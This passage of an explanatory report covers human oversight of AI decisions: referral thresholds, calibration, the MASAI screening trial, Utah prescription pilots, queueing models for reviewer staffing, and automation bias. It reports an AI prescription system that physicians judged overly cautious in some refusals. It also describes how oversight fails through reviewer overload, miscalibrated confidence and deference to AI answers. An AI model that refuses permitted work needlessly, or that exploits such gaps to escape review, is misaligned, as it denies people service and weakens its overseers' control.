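No item on the EDPS checklist has a pass mark. An organisation could measure a detection rate of 10%, report it to management every quarter and still tick several boxes. The EDPS says the checklist is for reflection and improvement, not for formally assessing compliance, so the lack of a threshold is not a fault. But an operator who cites a completed checklist as proof of safety should still have to show the figures behind it.

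### Do oversight laws make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found three common approaches. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require human input to be meaningful. Green's first objection is that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, and he cites experiments in which they struggled to tell good algorithmic advice from bad.

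His second objection follows from the first. If review doesn't work but people believe it does, a government can use it to justify adopting a flawed algorithm. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the person who approved the decision.

M. C. Elish had already named this kind of blame in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, even if that human had little control, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

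The Uber test car crash in Tempe is a more complicated case because the safety driver and the company were both at fault. The driver had been watching a television show and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but federal investigators criticised its weak supervision of drivers and its failure to deal with automation complacency.

Green's first objection is too broad if it means that reviewers never help, since the breast-screening arbitrators corrected many of an AI's mistaken recalls. It is much stronger as a demand for evidence about each system. The ICO's recruitment findings support his second objection, because employers believed that human involvement took them outside the rules and so did not give candidates the safeguards they were owed. The findings also show that a regulator can reject an employer's claim of human involvement.

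Privacy law partly addresses the worry about blame, since the Dutch authority fined the company and not its staff. The EDPS warns against using a human to deflect accountability, and its checklist includes systemic reviews after failures instead of scapegoating. Neither the fine nor the guidance would prevent an employer from firing a reviewer over an error she had no realistic chance of catching.

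Johann Laux accepts much of the criticism but draws a different conclusion. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argues that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and that institutions should plan for this. Democracies don't rely on officials being wise and honest, and Laux borrows six principles from their design:

- Overseers justify their decisions.
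- They serve for limited periods.
- They decide collectively.
- No institution has unlimited powers.
- People can challenge decisions and hold overseers to account.
- The process is transparent.

These principles would help against a lazy or compromised reviewer, but they do less about missing information. If two reviewers checked each of the bank's account closures and their mistakes were independent, they would catch about 31% of the errors instead of 17%. If both read the same misleading records, the second might catch almost no additional errors. Letting customers explain their transfers before the closure could do more, because it would give the reviewers new information.

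Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, government agencies should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. The bank isn't a government agency, but it could test its reviewers on seeded errors before launching the account-closure system. If they caught only one in six, the bank would have a good reason not to launch.

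The EDPS also warns in its checklist that oversight is no substitute for sound design, and that a system needing frequent intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until someone has fixed the problem. It doesn't define "frequent". The bank refers only 4% of its payments for review, but its reviewers have to correct about 45 wrong decisions every day, and they miss 75 more.

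## Choosing which cases reach a person

The common referral rule is a confidence threshold. The AI attaches a probability to each decision, and a person reviews every case where that probability is below a fixed level, such as 90%. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the version that social networks typically use, which has two thresholds. Software removes a post if its estimated harmfulness is above the upper threshold, leaves it up if the estimate is below the lower one, and refers anything in between to a moderator. Large networks have to leave nearly everything to software. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer.

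A confidence threshold is only as reliable as the probabilities it uses. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Suppose the imaginary bank refers the payments its AI is least confident about, and the AI is perfectly calibrated. The 480 referrals contain 84 wrong decisions, so the AI's average confidence in them is 82.5%. Its average confidence in the other 11,520 payments is about 99.7%, and 36 of those decisions are wrong. Calibration lets the bank predict the number of confident errors but doesn't eliminate them.

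Without calibration the bank can't predict even that. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list as one of the ways agents built on language models are unreliable that they often misstate their confidence.

A model can also be calibrated on average but badly calibrated for one group. Suppose the AI reports 98% confidence on each of 1,000 payments and gets 20 wrong, as expected. If 15 of those errors are among the 100 payments to newly opened accounts, the AI is right about such accounts only 85% of the time. Under a 90% threshold, all 100 should go to a reviewer, but none do because the AI reports 98% confidence on each. The bank therefore has to check calibration separately for each kind of payment, and it can't do that in advance for a scam nobody has seen yet.

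A threshold also doesn't account for what a mistake would cost. It sends a £20 payment at 60% confidence to a reviewer but lets a £20,000 payment at 95% through without review.

### What a minute of review is worth

Reviewers' time is limited, so the bank should ask how much harm each minute of review prevents. Let *p* be the chance that the AI's decision is wrong and *L* the loss if that decision stands. A reviewer recognises a wrong decision with probability *d*, the detection rate, so on average a review prevents a loss of *p* × *L* × *d*.

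The AI is right with probability 1 − *p*. In that case the reviewer may still change the decision, with probability *f*, at a cost of *K*. On average these false overrides cost (1 − *p*) × *f* × *K*. If the review takes *t* minutes:

> value of review per minute = (p·L·d − (1 − p)·f·K) / t

Suppose the bank's reviewers catch 60% of wrong decisions and change 2% of right ones. Type A payments are small ones that the AI often misjudges, and type B payments are large ones that it almost always gets right.

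| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the AI is wrong (*p*) | 30% | 2% |
| Loss if a wrong decision stands (*L*) | £50 | £20,000 |
| Cost of a false override (*K*) | £5 | £200 |
| Minutes needed (*t*) | 4 | 8 |
| Average saving from caught errors | £9.00 | £240.00 |
| Average cost of false overrides | £0.07 | £3.92 |
| **Value per minute** | **about £2.20** | **about £29.50** |

A minute of review is worth 13 times as much on type B cases as on type A cases, but a confidence threshold would refer type A first because the AI is far more confident about type B. The share of wrong type B decisions that reviewers catch would have to fall from 60% to about 5% before a minute was worth the same on both types.

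However, the value of reviewing type B depends heavily on *p*. If the AI were wrong about 0.2% of these payments instead of 2%, a minute of review would be worth about £2.50. Confidence levels of 98% and 99.8% both pass any ordinary threshold, but a minute of review is worth twelve times as much at 98%. A bank that ranks cases this way needs accurate probabilities at the top of the confidence scale, where errors are rare and it has the least data.

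The choice of rule also affects the safety claim. Suppose 60 type A and 15 type B payments come up in a day, and one reviewer has four hours for them. If she takes the least certain payments first, she spends all four hours on type A, stops about 11 errors and saves about £540. If she starts with type B, she can review all 15 plus 30 of type A, which saves about £3,800 but stops only five or six errors. If the bank had promised to stop a share of all errors, as in the model claim above, starting with type B could break that promise despite saving seven times as much money. The bank should therefore choose the referral rule and the wording of the claim together.

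Review can also do more harm than good. If a wrong AI decision and a false override are equally harmful, these reviewers do net harm wherever the AI is wrong less than about 3.2% of the time. The bank's AI is wrong 1% of the time overall, so reviewers given a random selection of such payments would introduce about three errors for each one they removed.

Lykouris and Weng arrive at a similar rule for social networks. They estimate the expected loss from leaving a post to the software, which takes the better of its two options, and they favour review where that loss is high. A type of post that is harmless on average can deserve review ahead of a borderline type if a few of its posts are very harmful. Their rule also refers fewer posts when the queue is long. But they assume that moderators never make mistakes, which amounts to setting *d* to 1 and *f* to 0, so their model can't identify cases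 that are better left to the software.

### What the formula leaves out

A customer whose payment the bank wrongly refuses can usually try again the next day, but money sent to a fraudster may be gone for good. *L* should therefore be the loss that remains after any later correction. Even then, the formula uses an estimate of *p* as if it were the true value. If the bank has underestimated *p* for reversible decisions, it can find out and compensate people, but it can't do this for irreversible ones, which is a reason to refer some of them even when they rank low.

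Some people also can't appeal. A customer with dementia may not notice that a payment went to the wrong person, and a job applicant rejected by software may never learn that there was anything to contest. The same error does more damage to these people because they don't get a second chance to correct it. They are also missing from complaint data, so if the bank uses complaints to estimate *p*, its AI will appear most accurate for the customers who are least able to complain.

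Measuring *L* in pounds has a related problem, because losing £50 may leave one customer without food for a week and barely affect another. The bank could weight losses by what each customer can afford to lose, or reserve some reviewer time for small payments.

The example above also used the same detection rate for both types, which may be too high for type B. A reviewer who sees only the records that the AI used might catch 10% of the wrong type B decisions, which would make her time worth about £4.50 a minute. Suppose ringing the customer doubles the review to 16 minutes but brings detection back up to 60%. The value rises to nearly £15 a minute, so the slower review is the better use of her time. If she could learn nothing new from a call or document, the bank gains little by referring the case, however large the payment.

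### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold accounts for the AI's errors but not the reviewers'. Learning to defer, a family of machine-learning methods, accounts for both. The developer collects past cases with known answers, along with the AI's and reviewers' decisions in each. Training produces a rule that refers a case if the reviewer's expected loss, plus a penalty for using the reviewer's time, is lower than the AI's expected loss. In the classical version, as Lykouris and Weng explain, the penalty is fixed and the reviewer answers immediately.

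Suppose the AI is right about 70% of payments to overseas charities and 90% of payments to builders. A threshold would refer the charity payments first. But suppose reviewers are also right about only 70% of the charity payments, and about 99% of the builder payments because they can ask for an invoice. Learning to defer would send them the builder payments, where they are more accurate than the AI.

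The method relies on reviewers staying as accurate as they were when the developer collected the data. Their accuracy can fall as experienced staff leave or people get tired. The new rule also changes the reviewers' work, since they may now see only builders. If their accuracy on builders falls to 85%, the AI will be more accurate than they are, but the rule will keep sending builders to them until someone measures their accuracy again and retrains the rule.

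Another difficulty is that reviewers supply answers only for the cases they see, so the AI gets no feedback on the rest. Lykouris and Weng call this selective sampling. Their algorithm refers some posts to moderators purely because an answer would help the software classify later ones, and it lets no more than one such post wait at a time. This should help the AI learn, but posts chosen for this purpose aren't a fair sample of the ones moderators never saw, so a social network couldn't use them to estimate how many errors it missed.

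### Sampling the cases nobody referred

The model claim already commits the bank to investigating a random sample of 5,000 payments a month from those its AI settled alone. Complaints can't replace this sample, because many of the people affected never complain.

The bank should draw the sample at random, with a known chance of selection for every unreferred payment. Investigators should gather new information, as the food-assistance auditors do, and decide each case before they see the AI's answer. The investigation can take days because it is meant to measure errors, not to stop the payment.

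Small samples are less reassuring than they look. If investigators check 300 payments and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. At the bank, a 1% rate would mean about 115 missed errors a day, roughly three times the actual number.

Cases need not all have the same chance of selection. A bank that worries most about large losses might investigate one in ten large payments and one in a hundred small ones. It would then count each error found in a large payment as ten in its estimate, and each error found in a small one as a hundred.

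Lykouris and Weng object to reserving a fixed share of reviewers' time for labelling, because it can waste capacity and doesn't adjust when arrivals fluctuate. Their criticism is fair if the only purpose is to train the AI, but for a safety claim, a sample that shrank whenever reviewers were busy would leave the bank with the least evidence about its busiest hours.

The sample can also improve the referral rule. If investigators keep finding errors among payments to newly opened accounts, the bank can refer all such payments to a person, however confident the AI is.

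### One radiologist or two

The strongest evidence on routing cases by an AI's score comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned almost 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to AI-supported reading.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a procedure in which an AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, from 8 upwards, marks on suspicious areas. The AI failed to score 0.8% of the scans, which by default went to the usual reading by two people.

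An interim analysis covered the first 80,000 women. In the AI group, the results by score were:

| AI score | Scans | Radiologists | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

The second radiologist therefore read only 7% of the scans, but these contained 85% of the cancers that screening found. The AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the other group. Radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the other, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that, across the whole trial, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

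Those figures don't count the cancers that screening missed. To find these, the trial followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. This follow-up serves much the same purpose as the bank's sample of unreferred payments, except that it covers everyone. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in *The Lancet* in January 2026, reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 with AI and 93 without.

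The difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the method passed. Screening also detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, a difference less likely to be due to chance. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started to use the method.

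Routing by score works better for cancer screening than for payments. A missed cancer is a serious harm to almost any woman, and most scans take about the same time to read, so ranking scans by the chance of cancer is close to ranking them by the value of review. Payments can range from £50 to £20,000, so ranking them by the chance of a mistake can differ greatly from ranking them by the value of review.

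At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so it does not show that an AI can settle low-risk cases alone. Leaving the scans that scored 1 to 7 unread would have saved radiologists about two-thirds of their remaining readings and missed at least six cancers. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) describes a retrospective Norwegian study of a similar approach, in which radiologists would read only the scans that the AI rated high-risk. This would reduce human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had originally found.

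The trial also changed several things at once. Radiologists in the AI group saw the marks and scores, and were told to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false. Lång and colleagues showed them the scores because they expected radiologists to look harder at scans they knew were high-risk. The extra cancers may therefore have been found more because of this help than because of the routing. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez adds that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system and fairly experienced readers. Sánchez notes that it did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

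Confident errors remain a problem even with a better AI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past Norwegian scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening. Some interval cancers weren't visible at screening, so no referral rule could have caught them, but Lång and colleagues cite earlier research in which 20–30% had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous scan.

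Where AI enters the process also affects how much work it saves. Roy, Sossavi and Molière, in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed different arrangements and concluded that triage consistently halves radiologists' workload. They warn that replacing the second reader with an AI may simply move the work to the people who arbitrate disagreements.

### Loosening review in stages

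A new AI has no record from which to estimate *p*. One solution is to refer every case at first and fewer later. Utah began a pilot on these lines on 5 October 2026, in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne from a short list of treatments for the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of physician review:

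- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
- From then until the 500th patient, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards.
- After that, they check a weekly sample.

Only the first stage is an override queue as defined earlier. In the second, a patient may have started the treatment before a physician looks at the decision, so review can shorten the harm but not always prevent it. The third covers a sample of cases that the AI decided alone. The first two stages avoid selective sampling, since physicians see every decision, not just those the AI was unsure about.

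Reviewing the first few hundred patients can't establish a very low error rate. If physicians find no mistakes in the first 100 patients, the AI could still be wrong up to 3% of the time, or 5% if physicians catch only 60% of its mistakes. After 500 patients without a known mistake, those limits fall to 0.6% and 1%. This may be good enough for mild acne treatments, where most mistakes do little damage, but it is weaker evidence about rare dangers. If one patient in 1,000 has a condition that makes a treatment unsafe, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients has it.

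The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical harm from the AI's output. The company therefore still has a financial reason to look for mistakes once physicians review only a sample of that output.

Utah's other prescription pilot uses an AI from Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions, and accounts differ on how it counts cases for physician review. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by a random sample of about 10%. The pilot covers 191 drugs, so 250 renewals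 in total would average little more than one per drug. Counting by class would give far better evidence about the less common drugs.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 28%, physicians considered the AI overly cautious nearly a third of the time. One of Doctronic's chief executives said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would spare physicians some needless referrals, but the AI could also approve some cases that they agreed it should not renew. Before changing the rule, Doctronic could test the new version on cases its physicians have already reviewed and count how many of each kind it would approve.

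## Working out how many reviewers are needed

Every case that a referral rule sends to a person adds to a queue that the same few reviewers have to clear. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) therefore treats how much to automate and how to use limited staff as a single decision. To make that decision, the bank needs to know how often cases arrive and how long each one takes to review.

At the bank, 60 cases arrive an hour, or one a minute, and a review takes four minutes on average, so each minute brings four minutes of work. The offered load, which is the arrival rate multiplied by the average review time, is therefore 4, enough to keep four reviewers busy all day. Dividing the load by the number of reviewers gives utilisation, the share of their available time that arriving work takes up. With five reviewers, utilisation is 80%.

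Four reviewers would keep up only if payments arrived at perfectly regular intervals and every review took exactly four minutes. In a quiet spell, some reviewers are idle and can't save that time for the next rush. A team with no spare capacity never makes up the lost time, so its queue keeps growing. Mathijsen (2017) explains in *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* that a queue is stable only if utilisation stays strictly below 100%.

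Little's law links the length of the line to the wait:

> average number of cases in line = arrival rate × average wait

If one case arrives a minute and the average wait is 2.2 minutes, the line contains 2.2 cases on average. Little's law holds however irregular the arrivals are and whatever order reviewers take the cases in, as long as the line isn't growing over the long run. At the same arrival rate, a manager who sees an average of ten payments in the bank's line can work out, without timing anything, that the average wait is ten minutes.

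Waits grow slowly at first and then very fast. For the bank's five reviewers:

| Arrivals an hour | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 50% | 13 seconds |
| 60 | 80% | 2.2 minutes |
| 67.5 | 90% | 6.1 minutes |
| 71.25 | 95% | 14 minutes |
| 74.25 | 99% | 78 minutes |

Going from 60 to 67.5 cases an hour adds an eighth to the work and nearly triples the wait. The team can finish 75 cases an hour, so its spare capacity falls from 15 cases an hour to 7.5. The team uses that spare capacity to clear backlogs, so each backlog lasts about twice as long. More cases also arrive during a backlog and have to wait.

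### The Erlang C formula

The waits in the table come from Erlang C, a formula that takes its name from the telephone engineer Agner Krarup Erlang. It gives the probability, *C*, that a new case has to wait because every reviewer is busy:

> C = B / (S + B)
>
> S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!
>
> B = (aᶜ/c!) / (1 − ρ)

- *a* is the offered load, which is 4 at the bank.
- *c* is the number of reviewers, here 5.
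- ρ is the utilisation, *a* divided by *c*, or 0.8.
- The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 5! is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120.
- *S* adds up the relative likelihoods of having no reviewers busy, one busy, two busy and so on, up to all but one.
- *B* is the relative likelihood that all of them are busy.

For the bank, *S* is 1 + 4 + 8 + 10.7 + 10.7 = 34.3, and *B* is 8.53 divided by 0.2, or 42.7. *C* is therefore 42.7 / 77, and about 55% of cases have to wait. If *t* is the average review time and *e* is about 2.718, two more formulas follow:

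> average wait = C × t / (c − a)
>
> share of cases waiting more than x minutes = C × e^(−(c − a) × x / t)

These give an average wait of 2.2 minutes, with about 4.5% of cases waiting more than ten.

### Counting back from the deadline

For a safety claim, the 4.5% of cases that wait longer than the ten-minute deadline matter more than the average wait of 2.2 minutes. Even 4.5% understates the problem, because a reviewer who opens a payment after nine and a half minutes has only 30 seconds to decide. If the bank subtracts the four minutes of an average review from its deadline, a case can wait for only six minutes, and about 12% wait longer than that.

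Many reviews also take longer than average. Erlang C assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. With an average of four minutes, 8% of reviews would take more than ten. Adding each case's wait to its review time gives the last column here:

| Reviewers | Utilisation | Average wait | Not opened within ten minutes | Not decided within ten minutes |
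|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 2.2 minutes | 4.5% | 20% |
| 6 | 67% | 0.6 minutes | 0.2% | 10% |
| 7 | 57% | 0.2 minutes | under 0.1% | 9% |

A sixth reviewer halves the share of cases that miss the deadline, and a seventh barely changes it. Hiring more reviewers would not get the share below 8%, because that many reviews take more than ten minutes even if they start immediately. If the bank could hold payments for 20 minutes instead of ten, its original five reviewers would leave about 2.5% of cases undecided. This would reduce missed deadlines more than doubling the team would, though the longer hold might annoy some customers.

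These figures also affect the model claim. Its calculation assumed that reviewers open in time 95% of the wrong decisions they are sent, and that 95% of their corrections take effect, for a combined rate of about 90%. On the formula's assumptions, that takes six reviewers. Five would decide only 80% of cases in time, so they would stop about 34% of the AI's errors instead of 38%. The bank would still meet its 30% limit, but with half the margin.

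So the bank should choose the share of cases that must have a decision by the deadline, then add reviewers until the formula gives at least that share. If the bank can't achieve that share, it has to change the deadline, the reviews or the claim.

Now suppose that arrivals double to a steady 120 an hour, a load of 8. Ten reviewers would bring utilisation back to 80%, but nine are enough for similar waits: 2.6 minutes on average, with about 5.4% of cases waiting more than ten. Mathijsen describes a rule of thumb for this, called square-root staffing:

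> reviewers = a + β × √a

The number β sets how much spare capacity the team has. Five reviewers for a load of 4 correspond to a β of 0.5, and the same β at a load of 8 gives 9.4 reviewers. Larger teams need proportionally less slack because random fluctuations partly cancel out in a larger flow of cases. At a load of 100, a team of 105 would be 95% busy, and cases would wait less than half a minute on average. With five reviewers who were equally busy, the average wait would be 14 minutes, so a large call centre's utilisation target doesn't suit a small team.

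### SARC's staffing condition

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes an architecture for AI agents that makes the staffing calculation part of the design. Every rule that sends an action to a person must declare a reversibility window, the time within which someone can still undo the action without the cost growing. The designer uses Erlang C to calculate the expected wait. If the wait is longer than the window, the designer has to add reviewers, change the referral rule or block the action. Besanson argues that the rule and the staffing must be set together, since the rule determines how many cases arrive.

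That argument is sound, but the condition compares the window with the *average* wait, so a design can pass even if many cases run out of time. This happens in Besanson's own purchasing example, where two reviewers take six minutes per case on average, are busy 42% of the time and have ten minutes to rule on an order. The formula gives an average wait of about 1.3 minutes, so the design passes easily. But the ten minutes must also cover the review itself, and the same assumptions imply that about a quarter of the cases get no ruling in time. SARC denies an order when time runs out, so these purchases would stall rather than go through without approval.

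Besanson also suggests giving the agent a summary of the rules when it plans, so that it proposes fewer actions that need approval. If this halves the referrals, it can help an overloaded team more than hiring would. The bank could also halve its referrals and almost eliminate waits by loosening its referral rule, but the AI would make as many errors as before, and the share that reach a reviewer could fall well below 70%.

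### One line or several

Mathijsen compares pooling, where all servers share one line, with giving each server a separate line. If the bank assigned payments at random to five separate lines, one per reviewer, the average wait would rise from 2.2 to 16 minutes, because one reviewer could sit idle while payments piled up for a colleague.

A bank might still want a separate line for its most serious cases. Suppose six of the 60 payments an hour are large transfers that it could never recover, and that they take as long to review as any other payment. It could take all payments in order of arrival, reserve one reviewer for the large transfers, or keep a single line in which large transfers go first:

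| Arrangement | Average wait, large transfers | Average wait, other payments |
|---|---|---|
| One line, in order of arrival | 2.2 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| One reviewer for large transfers, four for the rest | 2.7 minutes | 7.9 minutes |
| One line, large transfers first | 0.5 minutes | 2.4 minutes |

On an ordinary day, reserving a reviewer for large transfers makes both groups of payments wait longer. The reserved reviewer is idle 60% of the time, while her four colleagues are busy 90% of the time. But reserving her protects large transfers from a surge in other payments. If those payments doubled, a single queue handled in order of arrival would delay the large transfers too, while a reserved reviewer would handle them as quickly as before.

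Giving large transfers priority in a shared line provides most of that protection with much smaller drawbacks. Even if other payments kept all five reviewers constantly busy, one of them would finish a case every 48 seconds on average, so a large transfer would wait less than a minute. Nearly all the missed deadlines would then be for other payments, and the bank should report the two groups separately so that good figures for one don't hide bad figures for the other.

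Lykouris and Weng reach a similar view of content moderation, where posts come in so many types that a separate queue for each would waste reviewers' time. They instead group posts that take about the same time to review. Separate queues still make sense for cases that most reviewers can't handle, such as those in a language they don't read.

### Where the formula misleads

Erlang C assumes that cases arrive independently. On that assumption, the bank would receive 30 or more cases in a ten-minute period about once in two centuries. But a new scam or a faulty software update could produce that many on any day, because the cases would share a cause.

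San Francisco's blackout was a burst of this kind. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday and a spike in requests created a backlog. At least three cars hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively. Changing the referral rule in this way is more practical than employing enough staff every day to handle a citywide blackout.

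Bursts may also come when the AI is least accurate. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a system whose reliability drifts, so that the same confidence score comes to carry a higher risk of error. The cautious response is to refer more cases, but the review team can't grow quickly, and retraining the AI can take anything from hours to weeks. They show that when the combination of arrivals and drift passes a certain limit, no referral rule can maintain safety standards without the queue growing indefinitely. The bank should therefore calculate how many reviewers it needs both for a normal day and for the number of referrals it would want to make when the AI is less reliable.

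Long reviews cause a different problem. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for a single reviewer, or for a team that works as one:

> average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + v) / 2 × t

Here *v* is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average, which measures how spread out they are. It is 1 for exponentially distributed times. In one of their examples, AI drafts cut the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but occasional errors come back for long repairs. With one task arriving every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without. For irregular arrivals, they replace the 1 in the formula with a similar measure of the gaps between cases.

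Suppose nine in ten of the bank's reviews take two minutes and the tenth takes 22, perhaps because the customer doesn't pick up the phone. The average is still four minutes, but *v* is 2.25. With five reviewers, the same correction is only approximate, but it raises the average wait from 2.2 minutes to about 3.6. The 22-minute reviews would also miss the deadline however many people the bank hired.

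Koole, Li and Ding (2024), in *Call center data analysis and model validation*, compared nine simulation models with 237 days of records from a call centre in Rotterdam and found that the exponential assumption did little harm in practice. But the real calls varied less in length than the exponential distribution implies, so the result offers little reassurance for a queue whose handling times have a longer tail.

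The largest error in their comparison came from ignoring short paid breaks, which took up 6.7% of staff time. Leaving them out raised the average error in the predicted share of calls answered within a minute from 3 percentage points to 8.5. If the bank's reviewers took the same breaks, their utilisation would rise from 80% to about 86%, and the average wait would nearly double to four minutes. The bank also has to cover holidays, illness and training. If each reviewer is away for a quarter of her working days, it has to employ seven people to have five on duty.

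Staff also work at different speeds. Koole and colleagues found lasting differences in speed between experienced agents, and new agents became faster over several months. Using one average handling time for the whole year, instead of each day's average, raised the error to 5.7 points. Tired reviewers may slow down late in a shift, and others may speed up when they see a long queue. Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts that reviewers in a congested queue will check fewer cases and spend less time on each, which shortens the wait but makes their decisions somewhat less accurate.

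Some of the formula's errors make it too pessimistic. Robbins, Medeiros and Harrison (2010), in *Does the Erlang C model fit in real call centers?*, found that it mostly predicted worse service than their more realistic simulation did, especially where many callers hung up. Erlang C assumes that everyone waits until they are served. A payment can leave the queue, as a caller does by hanging up, if the bank's software removes it once its deadline has passed. The share of cases that nobody opens in time would then fall from 4.5% to about 1%, because reviewers would no longer spend time on payments that had already gone out.

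When these complications matter, the bank can simulate its queue. The program takes arrival times from past records, gives each case to a free reviewer and picks a review time from those recorded. It also sends reviewers on breaks and removes cases at the deadline. The bank simulates each day many times, counts the cases decided in time, then adds a reviewer and tries again. Koole and colleagues simulated each of their days 1,000 times. Even their best models were off by about three percentage points on average and tended to be slightly optimistic, so the bank should have somewhat more reviewers than the number it gets from the simulation. It should also simulate surges that aren't in its records, such as an hour in which a new scam triples the referrals.

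## Why reviewers miss errors they are shown

Adding reviewers can get a case opened before its deadline, but whoever opens it still has to notice that the AI is wrong. The imaginary bank assumed that its reviewers notice 60% of the AI's errors. Researchers have measured detection rates from 14% to 92%, depending on the task and on what the reviewers saw. The four most studied causes of low rates are the influence of the AI's answer, the rarity of its errors, the number of requests a reviewer has already approved, and time pressure.

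### The influence of the AI's answer

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out an "irony of automation", that the more a system does by itself, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues now apply this idea to AI agents. In later experiments on automation bias, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and others separated omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, from commission errors, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice. A reviewer in an override queue sees the AI's answer, so she is mostly at risk of commission errors. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, reports that Skitka and colleagues argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that automation bias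 affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

Recent medical experiments mostly support them. In one that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions from what they believed was an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among novices and from 82% to 46% among experts. Clinicians did better in a study cited in *Black Box Warning*. Software had wrongly labelled heart traces as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases.

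*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free recommendations, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult the AI.

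The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. The errors still affected physicians who had taken the course, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

All of these reviewers had to work out the right answer themselves. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made the task much easier by showing 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise, a list of which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which should have received an 8, and others saw one with a single correct answer, which should have received a 2. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the proposed mark came from either a colleague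 or an AI.

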